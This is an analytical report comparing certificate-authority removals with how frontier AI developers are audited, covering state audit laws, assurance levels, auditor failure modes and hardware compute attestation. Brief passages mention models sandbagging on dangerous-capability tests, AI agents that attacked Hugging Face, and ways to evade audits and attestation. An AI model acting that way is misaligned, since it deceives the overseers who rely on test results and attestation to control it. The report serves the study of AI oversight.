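Firmaprofesional, a Spanish CA, lost its place in Chrome over the structure of its hierarchy. Chrome had decided that roots for websites should not also support smart cards, timestamps and other services. According to the CA's own account, *Firmaprofesional* (clopez, 2026), it twice confirmed in surveys that it had read the new policy and intended to comply, but it left three other requests from Chrome unanswered and never turned its migration plans into a timetable. The requirement took effect on 15 June 2026, and Chrome announced the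 phase-out on 10 July. By the end of August, DigiCert was issuing all of Firmaprofesional's public web certificates and only 948 of the old ones had not expired, so removing a CA of this size causes little disruption.

Between September 2011 and October 2026, browser makers publicly withdrew trust from CAs on about a dozen well-known occasions, or about once every 15 months. The CAs were DigiNotar, China's CNNIC, WoSign with StartCom, Symantec, Venezuela's PROCERT, Certinomis, Camerfirma, TrustCor, e-Tugra, Entrust, Chunghwa Telecom with Netlock, and eMudhra. The rate is higher if quiet phase-outs such as Firmaprofesional's are included.

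### Where the customers go

The root stores still list dozens of CA owners, but websites depend on very few of them. Let's Encrypt, GlobalSign and Sectigo together had about 94% of the market in May 2026, according to W3Techs. The sum of the squared market shares, which economists often use to measure concentration, is about 0.5, the same as in a market with two CAs of equal size.

Removal can increase this concentration. Symantec's and Firmaprofesional's business went to DigiCert, and Entrust's went to Sectigo. Each removal eliminated a weak CA but made one of the remaining CAs a little harder to remove.

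Let's Encrypt is the extreme case. Its certificates last at most 90 days, so if Chrome set a cut-off date for it, more than 700 million websites would need a new CA within about three months. Other CAs would have to take on nearly eight million websites a day. Browser makers could not credibly threaten Let's Encrypt with the two months' notice they gave Netlock. Fortunately, it is a nonprofit with a good record, though fear of removal probably contributes little to its good behaviour.

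### GoDaddy's 404,607 certificates

Websites can lose their certificates even when the CA stays in business. In October 2026 an outsider noticed that some of GoDaddy's certificates did not match its policy document. The mismatch was in the identifiers and links that show which policy applies, not in keys or domain names. Mozilla's *GoDaddy* record of the incident, which GoDaddy wrote, reports 404,607 affected certificates. About 98% were of the most basic type, issued under GoDaddy's Starfield brand.

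GoDaddy stopped issuing certificates, corrected the document and resumed. It still had to revoke the affected certificates it had already issued. The industry's rules give a CA five days to revoke any certificate that doesn't comply with the CA's own policy document, even if the mistake was in the document.

GoDaddy missed the deadline. According to Mozilla's *GoDaddy* record on the delay, the company began contacting customers on 14 October, and used email, text messages and phone calls. By the deadline late on 18 October, it had revoked 170,566 certificates, or 42%. By the next morning, it had revoked 56%. The affected customers included government bodies, financial firms and health services.

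The revocations harmed website owners and their visitors. *GoDaddy Revokes 404,607 SSL Certificates After Policy Errors* (Ahmed, 2026) lists some Gibraltar government websites among those affected. *403 643 сертификата — в мусор* (Antipov, 2026) points out that browsers were warning people of danger when there was no attacker. Such false alarms also teach people to ignore real warnings.

Other CAs have had the same trouble. In 2024 DigiCert discovered that it had left out an underscore when checking control of some domains. According to Mozilla's *DigiCert* (2024), the company planned to revoke the certificates within 24 hours, but extended the deadline to 120 hours after discussing the impact with root programs. SecurityWeek's *Incident Response* reports that 83,000 certificates were affected and that critical infrastructure operators had asked for more time. One customer, the health payments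 company Alegeus, obtained a temporary court order to stop DigiCert from revoking its certificates.

In July 2026 HARICA, a Greek CA that serves universities, had to revoke nearly four months' worth of server certificates. CESNET's *Information on HARICA Incidents* (2026), a notice from the Czech academic network, warned administrators that these included certificates they had just renewed because of an earlier HARICA incident.

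If CAs had to revoke only dangerous certificates, each CA would decide which of its own mistakes were dangerous, which is roughly what Entrust tried to do. Mass revocations of harmless certificates also give CAs practice for emergencies. After four days, GoDaddy had revoked less than half of the certificates in its mass revocation. If a thief had stolen the key behind them, the sites would have needed replacements within hours. A better rule might allow more time for paperwork errors than for security failures, provided that someone other than the CA decides which is which.

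### Shorter lifetimes and automatic renewal

Websites can replace certificates more easily if they are used to doing it. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum voted to shorten the maximum life of a certificate in stages. Machine Herald (2026) gives the limits as 398 days until March 2026, 200 days from then, 100 from March 2027 and 47 from March 2029.

This makes a cut-off date take full effect much sooner. If sites renew at evenly spread times, certificates with a 398-day life have an average of 199 days left at the cut-off, and the last one expires after 13 months. With a 47-day life, the average is under 24 days and the last one expires in less than seven weeks. A CA as large as Symantec would still be hard to replace, but its old certificates would no longer remain valid for years.

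Nobody wants to replace certificates by hand every few weeks, so shorter lives push sites towards ACME, a protocol for automatic renewal. Software on the web server asks the CA for a certificate, publishes the random value that proves control of the domain, and installs the result. A newer addition lets the CA call for early replacement:

1. The server's software regularly asks the CA when it should renew.
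2. If the CA has to revoke a batch of certificates, it changes its answer to a date in the past.
3. The software sees that it is overdue and renews immediately, before the revocation takes effect.

With this in place, an incident like GoDaddy's could pass without most website owners noticing. To change CA, an owner usually has to edit the CA's address in the software's settings, and perhaps a CAA record. Some web servers, such as Caddy, automatically try a second CA if the first fails. This fallback is about the best available answer to dependence failure, because the site has a replacement ready before it needs one.

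The rules don't require revocation for certificates that last a week or less, since a bad one soon expires. But a site that uses such certificates goes offline within days if its CA stops working and it has no second CA.

A website can change certificate authorities by editing a line in a settings file. AI developers can't yet change auditors that easily, because a new auditor would need months to learn how the company works.

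### The power of the browser makers

Supporters of the root programs argue that removing CAs is the only discipline that works. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025), a blog post about Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, describes CAs that blame superficial causes, repeat their mistakes and break their promises to improve. It argues that CAs can't excuse breaking a rule by saying that security wasn't affected, because they agreed to the rules when they joined. The root programs also do much of their work in public. CAs have to explain their failures in Mozilla's bug tracker, where anyone can question them.

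The penalty is severe. *eMudhra kills its certificate business after researchers cracked its private keys* (Otto, 2026) reports that eMudhra's shares fell 40% in the two days after disclosure. The company's chairman also blamed its exit on rising compliance costs and competition from free certificates. eMudhra had other businesses, but many CAs sell only certificates and would have to close if they were removed.

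Discipline does not reach everyone, however, as Microsoft's trust in the Croatian CA Fina showed. Unmitigated Risk warns that an attacker could search the public logs for CAs with a record of errors and pick one that some software still accepts. Microsoft and Google also run CAs that compete with those their root programs can remove. When Microsoft's CA decided not to revoke all of a batch of faulty certificates within five days, a commenter in Mozilla's *Microsoft PKI Services* record asked how it hoped to remain trusted after what had happened to Entrust. There is no good evidence that either company has abused its dual role, but an accounting firm in the same position would have to give up one of the roles.

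Critics also object that nobody elected the browser makers. Governments originally expected to do this job themselves. In *The Emergence of Public Key Infrastructures*, Mueller (2026) recounts that Utah passed a law in 1995 making a state agency the root CA, and that Malaysia and several other US states followed. The US government was also trying to get access to people's private keys at the time, which made official control of certificates less attractive. Private companies built the web's system instead, and government CAs now take part in it on the same terms as private ones. eMudhra's history fits this account. According to MK, in *How eMudhra, India's biggest digital certificate firm*, the company used its credentials from the government's Digital India programme to win browser trust in 2018. Those credentials did not stop browser makers in the United States from acting against it in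 2026, and India's government ordered its investigation only after they had done so.

Website owners have little say either. Srivastava and colleagues note that owners have no direct seat in the CA/Browser Forum, where CAs are supposed to represent them. If a browser maker stops trusting a CA, the websites that use it can't appeal and get no compensation from the browser maker. Some sites lose their certificates because of their owners' nationality. *GlobalSign начал отзывать SSL-сертификаты у российских компаний* (Antipov, 2026) reports that GlobalSign began revoking Russian companies' certificates in bulk in June 2026, affecting 15,000 to 20,000 domains. Russia has run a state CA since 2022, but the main Western browsers don't accept it.

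The European Union has tried to take back some of this power with a 2024 law that requires browsers to recognise certain website certificates from CAs that European governments have approved. Hundreds of security researchers objected to an earlier draft because it could have forced browsers to keep trusting a CA that had failed. The final law lets browser makers take precautionary measures after a security breach, but they must notify the authorities and give reasons.

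The complaint that root programs lack accountability is valid, but the alternatives have a worse record so far. Auditors missed the failures at DigiNotar, WoSign and eMudhra, and the Dutch government asked browser makers to be lenient with DigiNotar after an intruder had taken control of it. The root programs acted because their own users were at risk and because they could enforce a decision within hours. Requiring them to give reasons and allow appeals after an emergency block would make them more accountable without slowing them down.

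## Who audits frontier AI developers and how an audit body could fail

AI auditing has no equivalent of a root program. No organisation reads every audit of a frontier developer, decides whose audits count and can drop a bad auditor within hours. Audits are also mostly voluntary, so developers decide whether to have one, whom to hire and what to show the auditor. This will partly change in 2028, when Illinois starts to require audits of the largest developers.

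### The Illinois audit

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit requirement as unique to Illinois, whose law otherwise resembles those of California and New York. The text of the law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies the requirement to any company that meets two conditions:

- It has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning.
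- Together with its affiliates, it had revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Each of these companies must hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies, if that is later. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with one section of the Act, which is mostly about the developer's own safety framework. The framework explains how the developer decides that a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it then applies and how it protects unreleased model files. The Act's definition of a catastrophe includes a single incident in which a model evades its developer's control and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of damage. Unlike a CA, which is audited against criteria it did not write, the developer sets its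 own thresholds and chooses its own safeguards, so an auditor could truthfully report that a developer had complied with a weak framework.

The Act's requirements for the auditor are brief. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", although AI auditing has hardly any yet. It must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the results.

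These rules leave gaps. The Act does not forbid an auditor from selling advice to the developer, or require the developer to change auditors after some years. It is also unclear whether the ban on financial interests covers an individual auditor who owns shares in the developer. The report must list the conflicts of interest of everyone who worked on it, so readers would at least learn about the shares, unless the developer redacted that part.

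*Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) objects that the Act describes a profession that does not exist. The objection is fair, but the Act allows about 18 months for the profession to develop, and a legal requirement is a good way to create demand for it.

### What the auditor sees and what Illinois sees

The developer must give the auditor all materials the audit reasonably requires, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying.

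The auditor's report has to cover, among other things:

- whether the developer has substantially complied, and any material deviations
- the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough authority
- the methods the auditor used and the kinds of information it reviewed
- the names of the people involved, with the lead auditor's signature

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify them as far as it safely can.

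The state has no clear right to the full report. It may request access, but the Act subjects this access to the same redactions. Another clause exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently thought the state might obtain one. The attorney general might be able to demand the full report in a lawsuit. Otherwise, the state depends on the developer's judgement about what to remove, whereas a root program reads the same audit report as everyone else.

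Illinois does not accredit auditors, keep a list of them or have a procedure for disqualifying them. The Act penalizes only developers, with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can sue. An auditor that approved anything its clients submitted would risk its reputation, and perhaps a lawsuit under other laws, but no penalty under the Act.

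### California's registry and the federal gap

California, by contrast, has created ways to approve and remove auditors but does not require developers to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026, citing "recent incidents", according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate expert auditors as independent verification organisations. The enacted text, reproduced on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designation and procedures for suspending or terminating it. The procedures must take account of misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity. A designated organisation may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses. The Office of Sen.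 Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary. But developers have some incentive to use it, because a court hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm may consider an audit as evidence, though not conclusive evidence.

The other law sets up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell a covered audit without registering. According to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), members of the public can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency can investigate and remove the auditor. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions can be exempt from some independence rules, and the state's accountancy board would investigate complaints about licensed accountants.

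Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) notes that both laws define a covered audit as one needed to comply with state law. This presumably means California law, so an auditor hired only for the Illinois audit might not have to register. Even if that auditor did have to register, Illinois will require audits a year before the registry has to open.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the bills because it expected a separate Californian regime to make AI rules more fragmented. Virginia may also create its own regime. Its HB 797 ordered a study of licensing for auditors, and in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition says it expects a bill in early 2027 if the study goes as planned. The coalition has advised legislators on several of these measures and strongly favours them.

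No federal law requires an audit. OpenAI supported both California bills and has urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements based on what AI systems can do. Illinois would let developers comply with a federal rule instead of its own, but only if the federal rule required independent audits at least roughly as strict.

### European and ISO rules for assessors

The European Union's AI Act relies on notified bodies, assessors that a national authority designates and can later suspend or remove. They check certain high-risk products, such as some biometric systems, but do not audit developers of general-purpose models.

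A 2025 code of practice calls for independent outside evaluators for the most capable general-purpose models. Developers may sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory can go without an outside evaluator if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The EU's AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so.

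If good auditors were scarce, a developer could therefore be excused from outside evaluation in Europe. It would still need an audit in Illinois, so it would have a reason to hire whoever was available.

ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, is closer to the way CA auditing works. It sets requirements for companies that certify other organisations' systems for managing AI. A national accreditation body checks these certifiers and can withdraw their accreditation. A certificate shows that an organisation has procedures for managing AI risks, but it gives little information about what a particular model can do.

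| Scheme | Who has to use it | Who approves the assessor | Who can remove the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, from 2028 | Nobody; the developer chooses | Nobody |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | A state agency | The same agency |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone selling covered audits, from 2029 | A state agency registers them | The same agency |
| EU notified bodies | Makers of certain high-risk products | A national authority | The same authority |
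| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most capable models | The developer, under the code's criteria | No formal procedure |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Accredited certifiers of AI management systems | A national accreditation body | The same body |

None of these schemes yet combines a compulsory audit of frontier developers with a public authority that can remove the auditor.

### Four levels of assurance

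Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor is in its conclusion, whether that conclusion is good or bad for the company. If two auditors both reported finding no serious problems, the levels would help readers distinguish a report based on three weeks of testing a model through its public interface from one based on a year inside the company.

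| Level | Length and access | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; the auditor queries several versions of one system and sees a few internal documents | Undisclosed systems; differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the insides of key systems, internal records and staff in several departments | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
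| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and hardware checks by several separate teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues describe the cost estimates as highly uncertain. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

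An AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the company's tests, checks that the model being examined is the one customers use, and interviews staff about whether they follow the written rules. At AAL-3, the auditor can see all major training runs and deployments as they happen. AAL-4 is meant for a relying party that expects cheating, such as a government that has signed an AI treaty with a rival. It depends partly on hardware attestation, so an audit at this level would be only as reliable as the compute attesters.

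The Illinois Act doesn't specify a level. Its requirement to assess internal controls goes beyond a typical AAL-1 audit, which focuses on one system. But the usual Illinois audit could not reach AAL-3, because Brundage and colleagues would require somebody other than the audited company to pay for an AAL-3 audit, while Illinois lets the developer pay. They would also have an oversight body receive the unredacted report and inspect the auditor's work, and Illinois has no such body.

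The Act's penalties look weak compared with these prices. A developer that skipped its first audit would risk a penalty of at most $1 million, about the same as the lowest estimate for an AAL-2 audit. That maximum is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company the Act covers. Bad publicity would probably be a stronger deterrent, and the higher limit for later violations should help a little.

### How many bodies can do the work

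Brundage and colleagues concluded that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist in December 2025, although a few assessments had reached AAL-1. Most outside evaluators could only query a model as an ordinary customer would, while a few had early or privileged access.

With a lower threshold, which counts organisations publicly known to have tested leading developers' models before release or to have reviewed confidential safety material, there are four fairly clear cases with a broad remit:

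- METR is a nonprofit in California that measures what AI systems can do on their own. It reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage work, which Brundage and colleagues count among the first AAL-1 audits. In August 2026 it published an investigation of OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Donors fund it, including about $17 million that the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme, arranged in 2024. METR has not charged developers for its evaluations, but has accepted free access to models and computing credits.
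- Apollo Research, founded in London, tests whether models deceive their developers or users. It has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release.
- The UK's AI Security Institute began in 2023 as a government taskforce with £100 million of public money. It tests developers' models before release.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the federal standards agency, does similar work on a voluntary basis.

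Some specialists also test models for particular dangers, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Irregular, a security company that tests models' hacking abilities, announced $80 million of investment in September 2025.

This count is uncertain because contracts between developers and evaluators are usually confidential, and developers sometimes use evaluators without naming them. There is also no agreed definition of a deep assessment, so including the specialists could double or triple the total. The count is a poor measure of capacity, because the same small team may be able to do one AAL-2 audit a year or several AAL-1 audits.

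The supply of auditors may be even smaller for the Illinois audits, because neither government institute is likely to work as a developer's hired auditor, which leaves two of the four. Accounting firms, law firms and security testers could enter the market. Brundage and colleagues suggest that they team up with AI specialists under a lead auditor who takes responsibility for the whole report. This would increase the supply quickly but risk repeating Comodo's trouble with its partners.

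Brundage and colleagues want a large and varied pool of auditors, partly to make a single point of failure less likely. To maintain quality, they propose an accreditation scheme and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that oversees US companies' financial auditors. This body would set standards, inspect audits and revoke accreditation. It would be AI auditing's closest equivalent to a root program, but no government has created such a body.

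### Intrusion

An audit body with several clients is an attractive target because one break-in could expose confidential material from all of them. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have stolen research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies, and an auditor with a small budget will probably be easier to break into than its clients.

No publicly known break-in at an AI audit body appears to have leaked model secrets or altered a report. The best precedent is from accounting. In 2017 Deloitte, one of the four largest accounting firms, confirmed that attackers had got into an email system containing client information. Deloitte said few clients were affected, but press reports suggested the attackers could have reached much more.

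The Illinois Act lets developers reduce this risk by keeping documents on their own premises. If the auditor can't copy anything, there is less to steal from the auditor. But an auditor who can't keep evidence will find it harder to defend a disputed finding. Brundage and colleagues want audits to be documented well enough for another auditor to verify the results, which is difficult when nobody may take notes. As a reasonable compromise, the developer could keep a sealed record of everything the auditor examined.

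An altered report might be easier to detect than a forged certificate, because the auditor can read the published version and object, whereas a browser accepts a certificate automatically. The danger is greater for a confidential report to a regulator or insurer, because fewer people see it. The auditor could sign the report digitally and send the regulator a copy directly, so that neither an intruder nor the developer could change it unnoticed. Illinois requires the lead auditor's signature but leaves delivery to the developer.

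### Dependence on the client

A developer can reward a friendly auditor with more work and punish a critical one by withholding access next time. Refusing fees protects METR from only part of this pressure, because it still needs developers' cooperation to do its work.

METR's report on GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in August 2025, is a documented example of such influence. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the report before publication because METR had seen sensitive information. There is no evidence that OpenAI softened the findings, and METR deserves credit for disclosing the arrangement. Still, readers would have more reason to trust the report if OpenAI had only been able to request the removal of specific secrets.

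Funding has caused problems too. In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. It later emerged that OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to many of them, and that Epoch's contract had restricted what it could disclose. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch was making a test rather than auditing OpenAI, but auditors rely on tests like this one.

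In financial auditing, regulators often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. Frontier AI has too few large developers for auditors to meet such limits easily. Brundage and colleagues name seven with published safety policies: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. If all seven paid equal fees to one auditor with no other clients, each would provide about 14% of its fees, which would pass a 15% limit but fail a 10% one. If two auditors split the seven, the one with four clients would get 25% of its fees from each, and the one with three would get 33%.

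Without other income, auditors could satisfy the rule only by having a monopoly, which would create another kind of dependence. Large accounting firms avoid this problem because they have thousands of other clients, but they might hesitate to offend an AI company that buys their consulting services or whose products they use. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on other payment models by the end of 2026, but the new state laws have not provided one.

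The Transparency Coalition has more confidence in reputation as a check on auditors. It cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books and collapsed after the energy company's fraud came to light. An AI auditor, like Andersen, would have a lot to lose from a scandal, but fear of losing its reputation did not stop Andersen from approving the books. Its collapse also reduced the number of major global accounting firms from five to four.

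### Shared tests and staff

A second auditor adds much less protection if it works the same way as the first. Suppose each of two auditors has an 80% chance of finding a particular flaw. If their work is independent, both will miss it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If they run the same test and interpret it the same way, both will miss it 20% of the time, as if there were only one auditor.

AI evaluators are quite likely to make the same mistakes as one another because many use the same public benchmarks. These benchmarks can contain errors or leak into training data, and a model trained on the answers looks more capable than it is. A test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests can instead make it look safer than it is, because a developer may train it to refuse the known requests while it still answers similar ones.

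Few experts understand frontier models, and many of them have worked for the developers or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members do so if they disclosed it. They also suggest that recent employees of AI companies could take narrow technical roles as subcontractors. These concessions are sensible while experts are so scarce, but they mean that several nominally separate audits could depend on the same few people. Developers also worry that an auditor they share with a competitor might pass on what it has learned.

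There is no publicly documented case of several AI audit bodies reaching the same wrong conclusion because they shared a test or employee, but with so few deep assessments, there have been few opportunities for it to happen. Brundage and colleagues require several teams with no shared dependencies only at AAL-4. Some of this independence would be worth requiring at lower levels, for example by having auditors keep part of their tests private from one another as well as from developers.

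### Deception by the developer

A developer could show the auditor a well-behaved model and give customers a different one, or leave a training run out of its records. Developers know that AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits are likely to miss deliberate concealment like this.

No AI developer is publicly known to have deceived an auditor in this way. One of the closest cases came in April 2025, when Meta submitted a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to LMArena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, and advertised the high ranking. That version was tuned for conversation and differed from the model that people could download. Meta had labelled it as experimental, so this was not outright fraud. LMArena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made the difference clearer.

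Financial auditing has much worse examples. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after it could not find €1.9 billion that was supposed to be in bank accounts in Asia. Its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for years. EY described the fraud as elaborate, but critics asked why EY had relied on documents supplied through a trustee instead of confirming the balances directly with the bank.

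Computing power is AI's equivalent of a bank balance. Training a large model takes an enormous number of chips for weeks or months, so an auditor who can account for all of a company's chips can rule out a large secret training run. The auditor has to get the figures from a source other than the company's own spreadsheets, or it will repeat EY's mistake. Brundage and colleagues call this compute accounting and consider it technically difficult. At lower levels, the auditor will probably have to take the company's word about its computing power.

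Companies can also obstruct an audit without lying, by refusing access or answering slowly. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors assume the worst when a company withholds something without a good reason, as financial auditors may do. The Illinois Act gives auditors a right to the materials they reasonably need, but no quick way to settle disputes over what is reasonable.

A model can also mislead an auditor without any instruction from its developer. Brundage and colleagues warn about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test of dangerous abilities. An honest developer may then unknowingly pass on false results. Certificate authorities face no real counterpart to this problem, because the domain names they check can't react to being tested.

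### Plain error

Honest mistakes will probably be the most common failure. In 2025, for example, the Australian arm of Deloitte, a large auditing firm, agreed to refund part of its fee for a review of the government's system for penalising welfare recipients, after a researcher noticed that the report cited nonexistent publications. The report, which Deloitte had prepared with the help of a language model, also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The government department maintained that the recommendations were unaffected, but a reader has little reason to trust an assurance report when the firm has not checked its references.

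Auditors can also examine the right things correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion about a company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways in which it can happen:

- The auditor examines the company's best-known product and misses a more dangerous internal model.
- The company changes a filter or gives the model a new tool after the test.
- Each component is safe, but the whole system is not. For example, a model may refuse a harmful request but carry out the same task in several innocent-looking steps.
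- The public service is secure, but the servers that store the model files are not.

An annual audit is badly suited to catching changes a company makes after the test. Krywko argues in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors' methods are also developing more slowly than the systems they evaluate. Brundage and colleagues propose that every report list the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and that the report be downgraded automatically when one of them changes. Certificates have a cruder safeguard, a fixed expiry date that applies whether or not anything has changed.

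Readers may also misunderstand a correct report. The public has long tended to believe that a clean financial audit rules out fraud, although auditors promise much less. People could easily misread AI audits in the same way. An Illinois auditor who reports that a developer "has substantially complied" will have checked the developer mainly against the developer's own framework, but journalists may well write that the company's AI is safe.

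## How compute attestation works and whose keys it rests on

In remote attestation, a chip signs a report on the software it has started. This could give an auditor evidence about computing power from a source other than the developer. The signing key is meant to stay inside the chip, so the machine's operator shouldn't be able to forge the report. But in 2025 and 2026, researchers extracted such keys from Intel and AMD server processors.

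### From the factory to the verifier

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes AMD's version of the technology in detail. This version protects a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software that shares a physical machine with others. A regulator might want to confirm, for example, that a virtual machine in someone else's data centre started with an approved test program.

1. When AMD makes the processor, it fuses secret values into the silicon. A small security processor on the same chip combines these values with the version numbers of its firmware (its built-in software) to derive a signing key. Every chip has a different key, and a chip's key changes when its firmware does.
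2. When the virtual machine starts, the security processor calculates a measurement, or fingerprint, of everything it loads.
3. The regulator sends the virtual machine a fresh random number.
4. The virtual machine passes this number to the security processor, which signs a report of about one kilobyte. The report contains the random number, the measurement, the firmware versions and usually an identifier for the chip.
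5. The regulator's verifier downloads the chip's certificate from AMD. It follows the signatures from the chip's key to a key for that family of processors, and from there to AMD's root. It compares the root with a copy it already had, because an attacker on the network could supply a fake one.
6. The verifier checks the random number and compares the measurement with the expected value. It also rejects reports from machines with outdated firmware, or with a debugging mode that would let the operator look inside.

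The measurement builds up piece by piece. Suppose that the machine loads firmware F, an operating system K and a test program P. With the same kind of hash function *H* that the certificate logs use, the calculation is roughly:

- *d*₁ = *H*(0, F)
- *d*₂ = *H*(*d*₁, K)
- *d*₃ = *H*(*d*₂, P)

The report contains only *d*₃. If the operator changes one byte of K, *d*₂ changes and so does *d*₃. Loading the same files in a different order also changes *d*₃.

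*d*₃ is useful to the verifier only if somebody inspects the code of F, K and P, repeats the calculation and publishes the expected value. If that person misses a backdoor, the verifier will accept the backdoored software, because the measurement is "identity, not behavior", as Asad and colleagues put it. The regulator therefore relies on whoever approved the code as well as on AMD.

Most AI computation runs on accelerators, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), controlled by an ordinary host processor. The regulator needs evidence about both. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), a verifier can confirm that an Nvidia Hopper-generation GPU is genuine and running in its confidential mode. *C8s* (2026), a design for running protected software across many machines, combines the GPU's evidence with the host's in one report.

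### Proving which model somebody tested

The measurement covers only what the machine loads at launch. A large AI model normally loads later, from a disk, so the approved software has to take the model's fingerprint itself. The software can list the fingerprints of the model, the test questions and the results, hash the list together with the regulator's random number, and put the hash in a 64-byte field in AMD's report. The regulator receives the list separately and repeats the calculation.

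*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes testing models in much this way. The protected machine loads the audit code, the test data and the model, runs the test, and publishes a proof that ties the result to the exact versions of all three. The developer doesn't have to hand over the model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests also hiding the test from the developer, so that the developer couldn't train the model on its questions.

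The same method could show customers that the model answering them is the one the auditor tested. This would have been useful when Meta submitted one version of Llama 4 Maverick to a public ranking and released another. But *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, found that the main cloud services don't offer it. Google sells protected virtual machines and an attestation service, and Amazon sells a protected environment called Nitro Enclaves, but customers can't request such evidence about the models they use through Google's Vertex AI or Amazon's Bedrock.

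Even a perfect report doesn't show that the test was any good, and it covers only the machine that signed it. If an operator with 10,000 chips supplies flawless reports for 8,000 of them, the regulator gets the same reports it would get from an honest operator with only 8,000.

### Checking limits on training

Unreported chips matter most for limits on training, because a limit applies to the total number of operations. Suppose a treaty forbids training runs of more than 10^26 operations. A developer trains a model with 0.9 × 10^26 operations on chips that supply reports, copies the model to unreported chips and continues with another 0.5 × 10^26. All the reports are true, but the developer has broken the treaty by using 1.4 × 10^26 operations in total.

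Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed an early and detailed answer to this problem, with three parts:

- The chip's firmware takes a snapshot of part of the model in its memory at random times and records the snapshot's fingerprint. Attestation confirms that the chip is running this firmware.
- The developer keeps a record of each training run. Inspectors check that the record would really have produced the snapshots and that the run complied with the rules.
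- Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can collect a large number in secret.

Hardware experts generally assume that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections, so Shavit did not expect attestation to be enough against a determined government. He therefore proposed that inspectors examine a random sample of chips for signs of tampering.

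The sample can be fairly small. If a share *q* of the chips holds an incriminating snapshot and inspectors choose *s* chips at random, the chance of missing them all is (1 − *q*)^*s*. To have a 90% chance of catching at least one, inspectors need

*s* = log(0.1) / log(1 − *q*)

This comes to 22 chips if 10% of them hold such a snapshot, and 114 if 2% do. Shavit's full formula also allows for the length of the run and the frequency of snapshots. If the world had ten million chips as fast as Nvidia's H100, the formula estimates that catching runs of about 10^25 operations would take about 77,000 inspections a year. Runs of about 1.3 × 10^26, slightly above the threshold in the Illinois law, would need only about 6,000, because a larger run occupies more chips. An organisation like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had 280 inspectors in 2021, could carry out either number.

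The scheme has gaps, some of which Shavit points out. Older chips may lack the necessary security features. Scientists use the same chips for work such as climate modelling, so some would need exemptions. Since the chip maker writes and signs the firmware, it could help a favoured developer by signing a version that doesn't keep accurate logs.

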